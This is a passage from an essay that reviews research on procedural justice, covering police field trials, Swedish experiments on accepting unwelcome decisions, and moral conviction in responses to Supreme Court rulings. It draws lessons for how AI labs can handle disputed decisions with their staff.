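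MacQueen and Bradford (2017) interviewed 55 officers in groups about a year later to find out what else had happened, and reported the results in *Where did it all go wrong?* The researchers had consulted officers when they designed the trial but could not brief everyone in person, so they wrote a short explanation for inspectors to pass down the ranks. In it, they told officers to work the points into a natural conversation.

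In nine of the ten units, most officers received only a spoken order to hand out the questionnaire and leaflet and use the memory card as a script, with no explanation of the purpose. In the remaining unit, officers did not hear about the points at all. Some officers refused to use the script, and others soon gave up. One tried it once and felt uncomfortable, and another stopped after a week of drivers looking at him and laughing.

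Many officers took the order as criticism. As one put it, "Who do they think they are? Telling us how to speak to people." The trial also came at a bad time, only eight months after eight regional forces had merged into one, and some officers complained that their new managers counted the tickets they issued but not the warnings.

If officers had ignored the order, drivers' ratings should have changed as they did in the other units. MacQueen and Bradford therefore suggest that resentful officers became slightly less polite or less talkative. This is plausible, but the officers were recalling events from a year earlier, and the researchers did not interview anyone in the comparison units, which had been through the same merger. The leaflet alone is unlikely to explain the result, since drivers who remembered getting it were more positive than the 20 who did not.

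If MacQueen and Bradford are right, the trial is evidence that fair process matters between senior officers and their staff. Senior officers tried to introduce fair treatment of drivers by issuing an order without consulting most of their own staff or giving them reasons, and the staff reacted much as the theory would predict.

### Training officers for crime hot spots

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) used a much stronger treatment. The study covered 120 residential street segments with a lot of crime, or "hot spots", in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly sent one of each pair on a five-day course in fair treatment, with role-play and a later refresher. The other officers had only a half-day briefing on hot-spot tactics. Each group patrolled half of the hot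 spots, for nine months in each city.

Observers rode along on 129 shifts without knowing which officers had taken the course. Interviewers surveyed residents before and after, aiming for seven households on each street. The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference with trained officers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair conduct, as observers scored it | 0.39 higher | Yes |
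| Disrespect, as observers scored it | 0.51 lower | Yes |
| Residents' view of how fair the police are | 0.10 higher | No |
| Legitimacy of the police on the street | 0.11 lower | No |
| Legitimacy of the police in the city | 0.11 higher | No |
| Belief that the police harass or mistreat people | 0.47 lower | Yes |
| Belief that the police use too much force | 0.34 lower | Yes |

The course clearly changed how officers behaved. Officers who took it also made over 60% fewer arrests than the other group. Residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force, but they did not see the police as noticeably fairer or more legitimate.

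Recorded crime was 14% lower on the streets with trained officers than on the others. Both groups had averaged about 3.1 recorded crimes a month in the six months before the trial. During the trial, the average fell to about 2.9 on the streets with trained officers and rose to about 3.4 on the others, so much of the difference comes from the increase on the comparison streets. Residents' calls to the police about crime did not differ significantly between the two groups, and neither did recorded crime in the six months after the trial.

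This is the best evidence in any of the three trials that fairer treatment changed what the public did, but it has weaknesses. An arrest usually produces a crime report, so officers who make fewer arrests may record fewer crimes even if people commit just as many. Weisburd and colleagues reply that crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests. That weakens this objection, although the differences among the cities were not statistically significant. Each group also had only 14 officers, so a few unusual officers could have affected the results. Finally, the researchers encouraged the trained officers to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others had only the goal of reducing crime, so the course may not explain the whole difference.

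Even if the fall in crime is real, Tyler's chain does not easily explain it, because perceived legitimacy did not rise. Weisburd and colleagues write that their findings "do not support the overall process model of police legitimacy". Crime may have fallen for another reason, such as fewer confrontations between residents and officers.

It is also possible that legitimacy rose by too little for the trial to detect. The trained officers supplied only about half of the police time on their streets, and residents still met untrained officers who answered emergency calls. Suppose, for illustration, that half of any improvement in officers' conduct carries over to perceived fairness, and half of that carries over to legitimacy. An improvement of 0.39 in conduct would then raise perceived fairness by about 0.20 and legitimacy by about 0.10, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of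 about 0.2 or more.

### Why correlations between perceptions are not enough

Surveys give much stronger support to Tyler's theory than the trials do. When researchers pooled 95 samples from 64 studies dating from 1990 to early 2018, they found significant correlations among perceived fairness, perceived legitimacy and compliance. In studies that followed people over time, fairness still predicted legitimacy, and legitimacy predicted compliance. Fairness did not reliably predict compliance independently of legitimacy, as Tyler's theory implies.

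The link between fairness and legitimacy is especially well documented. Chan, Bradford and Stott (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, combined 123 studies with about 200,000 participants and found a significant correlation. The link was no stronger among people who identified more with the group, contrary to the group-value model's prediction that fair treatment matters more to them. The results better fit an account in which fair treatment strengthens identification, which then raises legitimacy. If the same is true in an AI lab, fair treatment might raise legitimacy as much among employees who feel little attachment to the company as among those who feel a lot.

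The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that none of this shows what a change in policy would achieve. In their 2020 update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, they still saw no good evidence that policies which make treatment fairer raise legitimacy and thereby increase compliance. Like Gibson, they object in part that legitimacy may shape perceptions of fairness, rather than the reverse. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* that obeying the law may also lead people to think better of the police.

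Suppose police treat two drivers identically during a stop. One respects the police, calls the stop fair and speeds less than the other, who distrusts the police and calls it unfair. A survey of many such drivers would find that perceived fairness is correlated with legitimacy and compliance, even though the officers treated everyone the same way. Retraining the officers might then change nothing. As with the interviews of dismissed workers, following people over time cannot rule out this possibility.

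Trinkner and colleagues report that Tyler largely agreed with the critique and acknowledged that there were few experiments. Other researchers have tried to fill the gap:

- Trinkner and colleagues put an experiment inside a survey that followed people over time. It used a vignette, which is a short description of an imaginary encounter.
- Posch, in a doctoral thesis, combined five online experiments on people in the United States and Britain with data from the Scottish trial, and concluded that fair process does have a central causal role.
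- In *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019) report that brief, friendly visits by police officers to people's homes substantially improved residents' attitudes.

These studies address part of the objection. The home visits show that real contact can change attitudes, but the officers were not enforcing anything, so residents had no unwelcome decision to accept. Vignettes let researchers control the treatment exactly, but participants can only say how they would react.

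*Prying open the black box of causality* uses the Scottish data to estimate how much of the effect of police contact on legitimacy passes through perceived fairness. The trial randomised how officers were supposed to conduct the stops, but it could not randomise how fair drivers thought they were. The estimate therefore has to assume that no unmeasured trait, such as a general respect for authority, affects both how fair drivers rate the stop and how legitimate they rate the police.

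Despite its negative findings, Nagin and Telep's update found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of fair process improves people's views of the police. Telep also helped to run the hot-spot trial, whose results came out two years after the update. Those results strengthened the case for training but did not prove the link to legitimacy.

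More recent research has mostly not studied compliance. Canales and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on whether training in fair treatment improves officers' decisions (*Shaping police officer mindsets and behaviors*). *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) describes how researchers around the world increasingly use vignettes to test whether police treatment affects public attitudes. Neither kind of study can establish that people obey more after an authority treats them better.

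### Obedience as a reason for fair procedure

An authority that improves its procedures should not count on greater obedience. No police field trial has shown Tyler's full causal chain, in which better treatment raises legitimacy and higher legitimacy changes what people do. An authority can more realistically hope that fewer people will feel mistreated, as happened at the hot spots, but even that took five days of training.

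The benefit probably also depends on how badly the authority treated people before. A lab that now announces cancelled projects in a two-line message is like the Queensland police, and could gain a lot by explaining these decisions properly. If managers already discuss such decisions at length, the lab is more like the Scottish police, and giving managers a list of extra points to cover would add little and might irritate everyone.

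Middle managers matter as much as the written procedure. Suppose a lab's leadership halts a training run and sends team leads a prepared text to read to their staff. A lead who wasn't consulted and thinks the halt is a mistake may read the text in a tone that makes the decision sound worse. The leadership would do better to explain the halt to the leads and hear their objections before asking them to defend it.

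Police trials may understate what fair process can do inside a company. A traffic stop lasts minutes and the driver may never see the officer again, whereas lab employees deal with the same leaders for years. But those employees may also have settled opinions that are harder to shift. A lab could test this by randomly choosing which teams get a fuller hearing before routine decisions about computing power, and comparing how promptly the teams report failed safety tests. That would measure behaviour directly, which most of the police research does not.

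If fair treatment does change behaviour, that would also raise MacCoun's worry that fair process can pacify people. In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher argues that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work.

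## Unwelcome political decisions: outcome against procedure

The drivers in the police trials mostly lost a few minutes, but a political decision can leave thousands of people living under a rule they argued against. Political scientists call their willingness to put up with it "losers' consent". Governments want that consent because they would rather not rely on force, and many scholars have told them that fair procedures will produce it.

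Political research fits some lab decisions better than studies of dismissals and traffic stops do, because releasing a model, like raising taxes, affects everybody at once, while a dismissal concerns one person. Political scientists also define outcome favourability broadly. They count a decision as favourable to someone if it matches what that person wanted, whether for selfish reasons or on principle. By that definition, if a lab releases a model over a safety researcher's objections, the outcome is unfavourable to her even if her shares go up.

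### Procedure and outcome in 27 experiments

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) doubted the scholars' advice in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. In 2009 they reviewed 500 journal articles on fair process and found only 52 that experimentally changed a procedure, of which three specifically studied whether people accepted the decision. So they ran 27 experiments in Sweden, changing the procedure in each and recording whether each participant got the decision they wanted.

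Eighteen of these used vignettes. In a typical one, participants read that their municipality might ban religious symbols in schools, and gave their own view. They then read that local politicians, expert officials or voters in a referendum had decided for or against the ban. The participants included 451 travellers at Gothenburg's central station, 259 teachers and other school staff, 126 political science students and several groups of high-school pupils.

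The other nine took place in high-school classrooms. The researchers gave each class about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Pupils discussed the choice, usually for about twenty minutes, and the class then decided by a procedure the researchers had randomly assigned. One round covered 21 classes with 483 pupils, and another covered 12 classes with 215.

Afterwards, participants rated how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with" the decision. The table shows effects on that willingness, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure column shows the gain from using the first procedure named instead of the second, and the outcome column shows the gain from getting the preferred decision. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

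| Experiment | Participants | Effect of procedure | Effect of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on religious symbols: referendum or experts | 312 | 0.097* | 0.397* |
| Class money: direct vote or representatives | 240 | 0.071* | 0.155* |
| Class money: experts decide, with or without voice for pupils | 118 | 0.015 | 0.177* |
| Class money: neutral or biased vote | 210 | 0.135* | 0.249* |
| Average of all 27 experiments | 57 to 312 each | 0.044 | 0.332 |

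On the original seven-point scale, getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by about two points, and a better procedure raised it by about a quarter of a point. The outcome had a significant effect in all 27 experiments, and the procedure did in only seven. On average, the outcome's effect was more than seven times as strong as the procedure's, and the ratio was close to two in only three experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues therefore understate their results when they describe the outcome's effect as "about twice as strong".

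Some of the procedural changes were mild, such as open instead of secret voting, and could be expected to have little effect. But even replacing a decision by experts with a referendum raised acceptance by only 0.06 on average across eight experiments, even though the researchers think direct voting is probably the most effective procedure a government has for winning acceptance.

Two of the classroom experiments are especially relevant to AI labs. When experts decided what to do with the money, letting pupils speak first raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. In most lab consultations, staff likewise give their views and someone else decides. In the other experiment, the experimenter sometimes forced a class to vote again to help the option that had lost the first vote. This open bias had the largest procedural effect in any of the nine classroom experiments. A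 lab that reruns a failed safety test until the model passes is doing something similar, and it may lose more acceptance than it could gain from another staff consultation.

The 27 experiments come from only twelve rounds of data collection, so they are not 27 independent tests, and the smallest had 57 participants. In six of the later experiments, everyone got the same decision, so winners and losers differed in their prior opinions. Vignettes may also exaggerate the effect of the outcome, which averaged 0.39 in the vignette experiments and 0.21 in the classrooms. But the effect of procedure was also smaller in the classrooms, at 0.02 compared with 0.05.

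Another experiment used a more representative sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a current national controversy, whether municipalities should be able to ban begging. Acceptance rose by 0.416 when people got the decision they preferred, and by an insignificant 0.024 when the decision was made by referendum instead of by a council. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) also found in survey experiments that people thought a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

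### Why losers rate the same process as less fair

Outcome can affect acceptance by two routes. People who get what they want accept the decision more readily for that reason alone, but they also judge the process to be fairer, which adds to their acceptance. Esaiasson and colleagues estimated both routes together with the effect of procedure. In the begging experiment, they found these links:

- A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123.
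- Getting the preferred decision raised perceived fairness by 0.258.
- Moving from the lowest to the highest rating of fairness went with a rise of 0.467 in acceptance.
- Getting the preferred decision also raised acceptance directly, by 0.295.

The referendum's effect through perceived fairness was therefore 0.123 × 0.467 ≈ 0.057. A small negative direct effect (−0.034) reduced the total to 0.024. The outcome's total effect was 0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295 ≈ 0.416.

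These numbers show how a survey can exaggerate the effect of fair process. Suppose a council bans begging and a researcher surveys the town. People who wanted the ban rate the process about 0.26 fairer than people who opposed it, and their acceptance is about 0.42 higher. The survey will therefore show that people who think the process was fair accept the decision more, even though everyone went through the same process.

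Statistically adjusting for the outcome solves only part of the problem. The remaining association of 0.467 is for a move from one end of the fairness scale to the other, which no realistic reform would produce. The referendum moved people about an eighth of that distance. The same caution applies to the arbitration study in nine American states, which found that litigants' judgements of the procedure predicted whether they accepted the award.

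Winning significantly raised perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 main experiments, often by at least as much as the procedure did. In a press release on the science news service idw, Peter Esaiasson says that "losers in politics easily get prejudiced". He and his colleagues assume in their model that perceived fairness affects acceptance and not the reverse, which they admit is probably too simple. But the small total effect of procedure does not depend on that assumption, because they assigned the procedures at random.

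The same bias appeared in a real dispute in a Swedish suburb of 34,000 people, which Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016) followed in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*. To save money, the local government proposed a school reorganisation that would have affected nearly 700 children. After months of protest, it settled on a smaller plan that gave about half of the protesters what they wanted. The researchers surveyed 214 protesting parents before and after the decision. At first 95% opposed the plan, and afterwards 47% were satisfied with the new policy.

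Parents who were satisfied with the decision became more satisfied with local democracy, while other parents' views barely changed. This link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far parents thought politicians had listened and explained themselves. Parents seem to have judged whether politicians had listened by whether they liked the result. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record whose school had escaped the changes, so they used satisfaction with the decision instead. Some parents may have been satisfied because they already trusted the council more.

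If a lab surveys its staff after a disputed release, it should expect the same pattern. Staff will tend to call the review thorough if they favoured the release and a formality if they opposed it. The lab could partly correct for this by recording everyone's preference before the decision and comparing only people who wanted the same outcome.

The bias may be weaker when the facts about a process are clear. In a 2012 study by David Doherty and Jennifer Wolak, people judged procedures impartially when they were clearly fair or unfair, but relied on whether they liked the result when fairness was ambiguous. This is a reason for labs to write specific safety frameworks. Both sides can check whether a lab followed a rule that two failed tests stop a release, but if the rule is that leadership will "weigh the evidence", each side can interpret the process as it likes.

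### What fair procedures might still achieve

Even small effects of fair procedure can be worth having. An authority that must choose between two groups cannot give both what they want, so how it decides may be the only thing it can improve for the losing group.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should compare participatory procedures with ordinary representative government rather than with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. In twelve experiments in Sweden and the Netherlands, the 5,352 participants rated a participatory process as fairer than a representative one, even when the result went against them.

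A recent experiment in South Korea supports this. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, asked 2,083 adults about building a park and merging local schools. Those who read that the local government had held citizen forums on the issue thought the process more legitimate, whether or not they got the decision they wanted. The gain was much larger among people who distrusted political elites, and minimal among those who did not. If the same is true in labs, open procedures might increase perceived legitimacy most among employees who already distrust the leadership. That would contradict the earlier suggestion from fairness heuristic theory that such employees are the hardest to sway.

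Both findings are about how people judge a process, so they do not contradict Esaiasson and colleagues, who also found that procedures usually affect perceived fairness but seldom have much effect on acceptance. Kim and colleagues did not measure acceptance because they thought a hypothetical scenario could not capture it well.

The other defence is that fair procedures build trust over many decisions, even if they do little for any one of them. Esaiasson and colleagues accept this possibility but did not test it. The best evidence for it is *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2023), a meta-analysis of 69 samples with 50,814 respondents. The average correlation between perceived fairness and political attitudes was 0.43. It was 0.51 for attitudes to institutions or the political system as a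 whole, and 0.40 for attitudes to particular decisions, rules and plans. We would expect this difference if process mattered more for lasting trust than for a single decision.

But the meta-analysis is open to the objection about surveys, because it only included studies that measured how fair people thought a process was. The correlation was about as strong under hybrid and authoritarian regimes as in democracies. Gulevich and colleagues take this as a sign that fairness matters everywhere, but it could equally mean that supporters of any government tend to speak well of how it works. The 37 publications they analysed include the Swedish experiments, so perceived fairness can be strongly linked to acceptance in the same data where changing the procedure achieves little.

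A proper test would follow the same people through a series of decisions made by different procedures, and none of these studies did that. Labs release models often enough to run such a test. Over a year, they could vary how fully they consult different teams and then measure trust in the leadership, including among people who lost most of the arguments.

### Listening, explaining and following the majority

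A government cannot hold a referendum on everything, but it can listen to people, explain its decisions or do what most people want. Esaiasson and colleagues compared these three responses in a survey experiment with 975 Swedes. Participants read about a proposal to let more people from abroad settle in Sweden. They gave their opinion of it and said what they believed the majority wanted, then learned that politicians had either adopted or dropped the proposal.

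One group read that there had been no significant public debate. A second group read that politicians had followed a wide debate closely before deciding. A third read the second group's text with an added sentence saying that the politicians had also explained their reasoning. The table shows the effects on a scale from 0 to 10, with an asterisk for statistical significance. The effects of listening and explaining are relative to the first group.

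| | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant got the preferred decision | 3.1* | 5.2* | 3.3* |
| Politicians listened | 1.2* | 0.6* | 1.2* |
| Politicians listened and explained | 1.0* | 0.3 | 1.3* |
| Decision followed the perceived majority | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Following majority opinion had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for whether participants got what they wanted. Many people are pleased when a government does what most people want, apparently because they belong to the majority. This suggests that a lab's staff poll showing 70% support for a release would do little to reconcile the other 30% to it.

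Listening increased willingness to comply by well over a third as much as the outcome did, a larger share than procedure had in most of the 27 experiments. Explaining seemed to add almost nothing, but this was a weak test of explanation. Participants read that politicians had given reasons but did not read the reasons, whereas the factory president in Greenberg's study spent about 90 minutes presenting charts and answering questions. Every group that read about an explanation also read about listening, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

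Participants in the experiment were also told that politicians had listened. The parents in the Swedish suburb had to judge that for themselves, and many thought the politicians had not. A lab would therefore do better to give evidence that it listened, such as a list of the objections it received and what it changed in response to each.

### Arrangements after the decision

Most research on voice covers the period before a decision. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, looked at what an authority can do afterwards. They proposed that the authority could announce the decision directly to the people affected, explain it publicly, give those people a say in how to carry it out, and soften its harmful consequences.

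Their Swedish summary of the research, *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), describes two survey experiments about closing a fictional school. In one, 2,911 participants reacted as members of the public, and half imagined having a friend with a child at the school. In the other, 3,704 participants imagined that their own children went there. After first reacting to the closure, they read a text that varied how the local government had announced and explained it, and whether parents could influence how it happened.

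The imagined parents were harder to win over, but their answers clearly supported the researchers' predictions. They responded better when politicians told parents about the closure directly, explained what it would achieve (better teaching, for example) and let them help decide how to carry it out. Dialogue with parents before the decision also improved reactions, but the later steps helped with or without it.

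When a lab has to halt a project without time to consult anyone, leaders could still tell the team in person, explain which risk the halt addresses, and let the team decide how to store its work and which experiments to finish safely. After a release that some staff opposed, those staff could help choose what the lab monitors and which findings would make it withdraw the model.

The experiments did not test a formal review or appeal, which could reverse a decision rather than only change how an authority carries it out. Leventhal thought people valued such a chance to correct mistakes, but an appeal that never succeeds could produce Folger's frustration effect. De Fine Licht and colleagues also stress that reading about a school closure is different from living through one.

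### Hearing from the people on the other side

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who lose a vote trust the decision more when they can hear from those who disagreed with them. They recruited 181 American crowd-workers to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants.

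About half of the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half of all participants saw an interactive map of the interviewees, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal. Participants who saw the map could click on people to read about them and hear recordings of them. This gave four groups of 42 to 48 people: interview and map, interview only, map only, and neither. Everyone then learned that each vote had gone against them.

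The map raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group reached its decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Support for the policies did not measurably change, so people trusted the process more while still thinking the decision was wrong, as losers' consent requires.

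The interview made people feel more heard (0.51) but did not significantly raise their trust. It also seemed to weaken the map's effect, which was an estimated 0.71 for people who had not been interviewed and 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) for those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had spent 45 minutes giving their views were more invested and took the loss harder. If that is right, a long consultation before a release might make an unwelcome decision harder to accept, as Hildreth and colleagues' work on raised expectations would also predict.

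The experiment was small, and the participants had nothing at stake in the result. Because they all lost, the experiment cannot compare the effect of the map with the effect of winning. It also cannot separate the effect of hearing voices from that of seeing how opinion was divided. The comparison was minimal, since people without the map voted and then learned little more than that they had lost. One participant who had the interview but not the map described judging the fairness of the process by its outcome: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

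The researchers also staged the votes, fixing every result in advance. They chose which interviewees each person saw on the map so that the average predicted support matched the result. People trusted the process more after seeing opinions selected to make the outcome look natural. A lab could let staff hear from colleagues on both sides of a disputed release, but its leadership could select the speakers in the same way, so someone outside the leadership should choose them.

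## A Supreme Court ruling on assisted suicide: fair process and moral conviction

The Swedish researchers did not separate people who slightly preferred a different decision from people who thought the decision deeply wrong. Linda Skitka, a social psychologist, argues that this difference matters because people who hold a moral conviction judge a decision by whether it is right, and a fair procedure does little to make them accept one they think is wrong. If she is correct, fair process will work worst on the staff who object most seriously to a lab's decisions.

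### What counts as a moral conviction

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes moral convictions from preferences, which are matters of taste, and from conventions, which are rules that a group happens to follow. People accept that conventions vary by place, such as driving on the left in Britain and on the right in the United States. They experience their moral convictions more like facts, which hold everywhere regardless of what authorities say. Across 21 issues, the strength of people's moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with how objectively true they thought their position was.

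People differ on which issues they see as moral, so researchers in this field ask them rather than deciding in advance. They ask how far someone's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong", usually on a five-point scale. This is different from asking how strongly people feel, since an engineer can be certain that a training run will fail, and care a lot about it, without seeing it as a moral issue.

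Skitka's reason for expecting procedure to lose its effect resembles fairness heuristic theory, in which people use procedure as a guide when they lack better information. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, argue that people who are morally certain of the right answer don't need this guide. Such people compare the decision with their own answer, and if the two differ, they conclude that something is wrong with the authority.

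People with strong moral views do not necessarily distrust authority in general. Skitka (2002) found no link between holding strong moral views on abortion, civil rights or immigration and how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to their views. According to the 2016 chapter, people are more likely to judge fairness in moral terms once their material and social needs are at least minimally met. If so, well-paid AI researchers should be more likely to do this than factory workers who have just lost 15% of their wages.

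### Before and after the ruling

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives. The Bush administration challenged it under the federal law on controlled substances. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal law does not prohibit Oregon's doctors from prescribing lethal doses. The ruling removed a key challenge to the Act, according to the Pew Research Center (2007).

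Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) used the case to test two predictions described in the project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Earlier research on fair process suggested that people would accept the ruling because they generally thought the Court's procedures were fair. Skitka's work suggested that people with a strong moral conviction about assisted suicide would care very little about procedure.

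The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults, with extra respondents from Oregon. Skitka describes the procedure in *Moral Combat*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain. They ran the first survey after the Court announced its calendar but before it heard the arguments, when about half of Americans supported assisted suicide and half opposed it. Respondents said how much their feelings about assisted suicide reflected moral conviction, how much they reflected religious conviction, and whether they saw the Court as legitimate, trustworthy and procedurally fair. After the ruling, the researchers asked the same people whether the outcome was fair, whether they would accept it as binding, and what they now thought of the Court.

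Many people who disagreed with the ruling still accepted it, but those with strong moral convictions tended not to. Moral conviction predicted acceptance and perceived fairness better than respondents' earlier views of the Court did. Moral opponents of assisted suicide tended to call the decision unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the Court was beforehand, while moral supporters tended to call it fair and binding.

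Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2018) report in *Moral and religious convictions* that, after the ruling, people who supported it out of moral conviction saw the Court as more legitimate than before, and people who opposed it out of moral conviction saw it as less legitimate. People with strong religious convictions about the issue also opposed the decision, but their view of the Court's legitimacy did not change. So an authority can rule against people's deep beliefs without losing legitimacy in their eyes. Skitka and colleagues suggest that religious beliefs depend more on authority, which may make religious people more willing to defer to a court. Moral and religious conviction were only modestly correlated (0.32).

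In a nationally representative survey of 727 Americans conducted before the ruling, people with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide were less likely to trust the Court to decide the issue correctly, while those with stronger religious convictions were more likely to trust it.

Respondents first rated the Court before it ruled, so the decision could not have influenced those ratings. But the study covered only one decision by one court, so it doesn't show how moral opponents would have responded to a fairer or less fair procedure. Also, most respondents were neither doctors nor terminally ill patients in Oregon, so accepting the ruling as "binding" required nothing of them.

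The Court decided only whether a federal law prohibited assisted suicide, not whether assisted suicide is right. Moral opponents still judged the Court on the moral question. Similarly, when a lab's safety committee decides that a model has passed the tests in the lab's safety framework, staff who think releasing the model is wrong may blame the committee, even though it was never asked to decide whether the release was right.

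### Napier and Tyler's challenge

In 2008, before the assisted-suicide study appeared, Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned Skitka's theory. Tyler's own theory holds that legitimacy comes mainly from fair procedure. The two reanalysed earlier data and found that procedure still mattered to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that whether such people accept a decision depends "primarily" on whether they consider it morally correct.

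Both claims can be true. The invented numbers below show how much two things might raise acceptance on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rise in acceptance (invented) | People with a strong moral conviction | People without one |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the decision they think right | 60 | 25 |
| Fair procedure | 5 | 20 |

Skitka and Mullen are right that the decision matters far more than procedure to people with a strong conviction (60 against 5), and Napier and Tyler are right that 5 is more than zero. But neither point shows that moral conviction weakens the effect of procedure. Showing that requires comparing the 5 with the 20. If fair procedure added only 5 points for everyone, moral conviction would make the decision matter more without making procedure matter any less. The Swedish researchers found a large gap between the effects of decision and procedure without singling out people with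 moral convictions, so a gap alone proves little.

The timing of the ratings also matters. People whose side loses tend to rate the procedure lower afterwards, which could exaggerate the importance of procedure in a reanalysis like Napier and Tyler's. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but it captures people's general opinion of the Supreme Court, which is a poor measure of how fairly the Court handled a particular case. A study that relies on such opinions may underestimate what a good procedure could achieve. Researchers have to vary the procedure themselves to settle the question.

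### Experiments on voice

In 2009, Bauman and Skitka studied a group decision about which charity should receive a donation. They gave some participants a say and denied it to others. The chosen charity's aims either matched or contradicted the participant's position on abortion. Participants thought it fairer to have a say, but having one made no difference to how fair they thought the choice of charity was. Among those with a strong moral conviction about abortion, only the charity's aims affected that judgement.

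A lab that holds a meeting to consult its staff could get the same mixed result. Objectors may sincerely agree that the meeting was fair and still find the decision just as unfair as they would have without the meeting. If the lab asks them only about the meeting, it will overestimate what the meeting achieved.

*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) describes a national experiment that comes closer to the comparison in the table. Participants imagined that the Supreme Court had either upheld or overturned legal abortion, and the experiment also varied whether people had voice. Voice made the Court seem more legitimate only to participants with weak moral convictions about abortion. Those with strong convictions judged the Court mainly by whether it agreed with them. This supports Skitka's stronger claim, that conviction reduces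 the effect of procedure, although the ruling was imaginary.

One reason may be that people who lose on something central to their identity stop believing that they were really heard. *When do fair procedures not matter* (Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies, with 108 and 277 participants. When a decision violated a central part of someone's identity, having a say did not make the process or the outcome seem fairer. This was partly because participants looked for a flaw in the procedure and doubted that the decision-maker had considered their opinions. Even a written record of what each objection changed might not satisfy a determined objector.

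In an earlier experiment, Skitka and Houston (2001) tested how far people would ignore procedure. Participants read about a criminal defendant who was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or of uncertain guilt. In some versions he was executed after a fair trial, and in others a vigilante killed him before trial. When his guilt was uncertain, the trial affected how fair participants thought his death was. When they knew he was guilty, they thought his death equally fair either way, and when they knew he was innocent, they thought it equally unfair.

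Skitka takes this as evidence that moral conviction makes people care more about ends than means. But a trial is partly a way of finding out who is guilty, and these readers already knew. They may have been indifferent to the trial because they had the answer, not because the case was morally important. Nobody in an AI lab has that kind of knowledge about whether a release will cause harm, though some may feel as if they do.

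The experiment also suggests that people can be too lenient about procedure when they like the result. If a chief executive halts a dangerous project by ignoring the lab's rules, staff who morally oppose the project may call the halt fair.

### Later rulings and what people do

Hanson and colleagues repeated the assisted-suicide study when the Supreme Court struck down laws against same-sex marriage, and Skitka says they found the same pattern. Alam and Rai cite similar findings about the Court's *Dobbs* decision, which overturned *Roe v. Wade*. These studies make it less likely that the first result was a fluke of one case, but they have the same limitation because the Court's procedure did not vary.

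Alam and Rai's own five experiments are about obedience. In the first, 528 Americans read about a man whom the police had punished for a peaceful but disruptive protest, either against government corruption or for people's right to treat animals however they liked. On seven-point scales, participants who read about the corruption protest rated the police less legitimate than those who read about the animal protest did (3.15 versus 4.50) and were less willing to comply with them in future (4.78 versus 5.49). In the third experiment, the researchers also varied whether the police had a reputation for fair procedure, but only moral agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey the law.

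Participants were paid 25 cents to read a short story and say what they would do, so this is weak evidence about whether people actually obey. The evidence also concerns an authority's general reputation for fairness, which may matter less than fair treatment in the particular case. The fifth experiment complicates Skitka's theory, because the pattern persisted when people's moral views were weaker. Procedure may therefore lose much of its influence even when people's disagreement falls well short of deep conviction.

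Mullen and Nadler (2008) measured behaviour directly. Participants read about a trial whose outcome supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their moral convictions. They were given a questionnaire and a pen, and asked to return both at the end. They were more likely to steal the pen when the verdict opposed their convictions than when it supported them. As in Greenberg's factories, people stole more after something they thought unfair, although here they had lost nothing themselves. The experiment varied the verdict but not the fairness of the trial, so it cannot show whether a fairer trial would have prevented the thefts.

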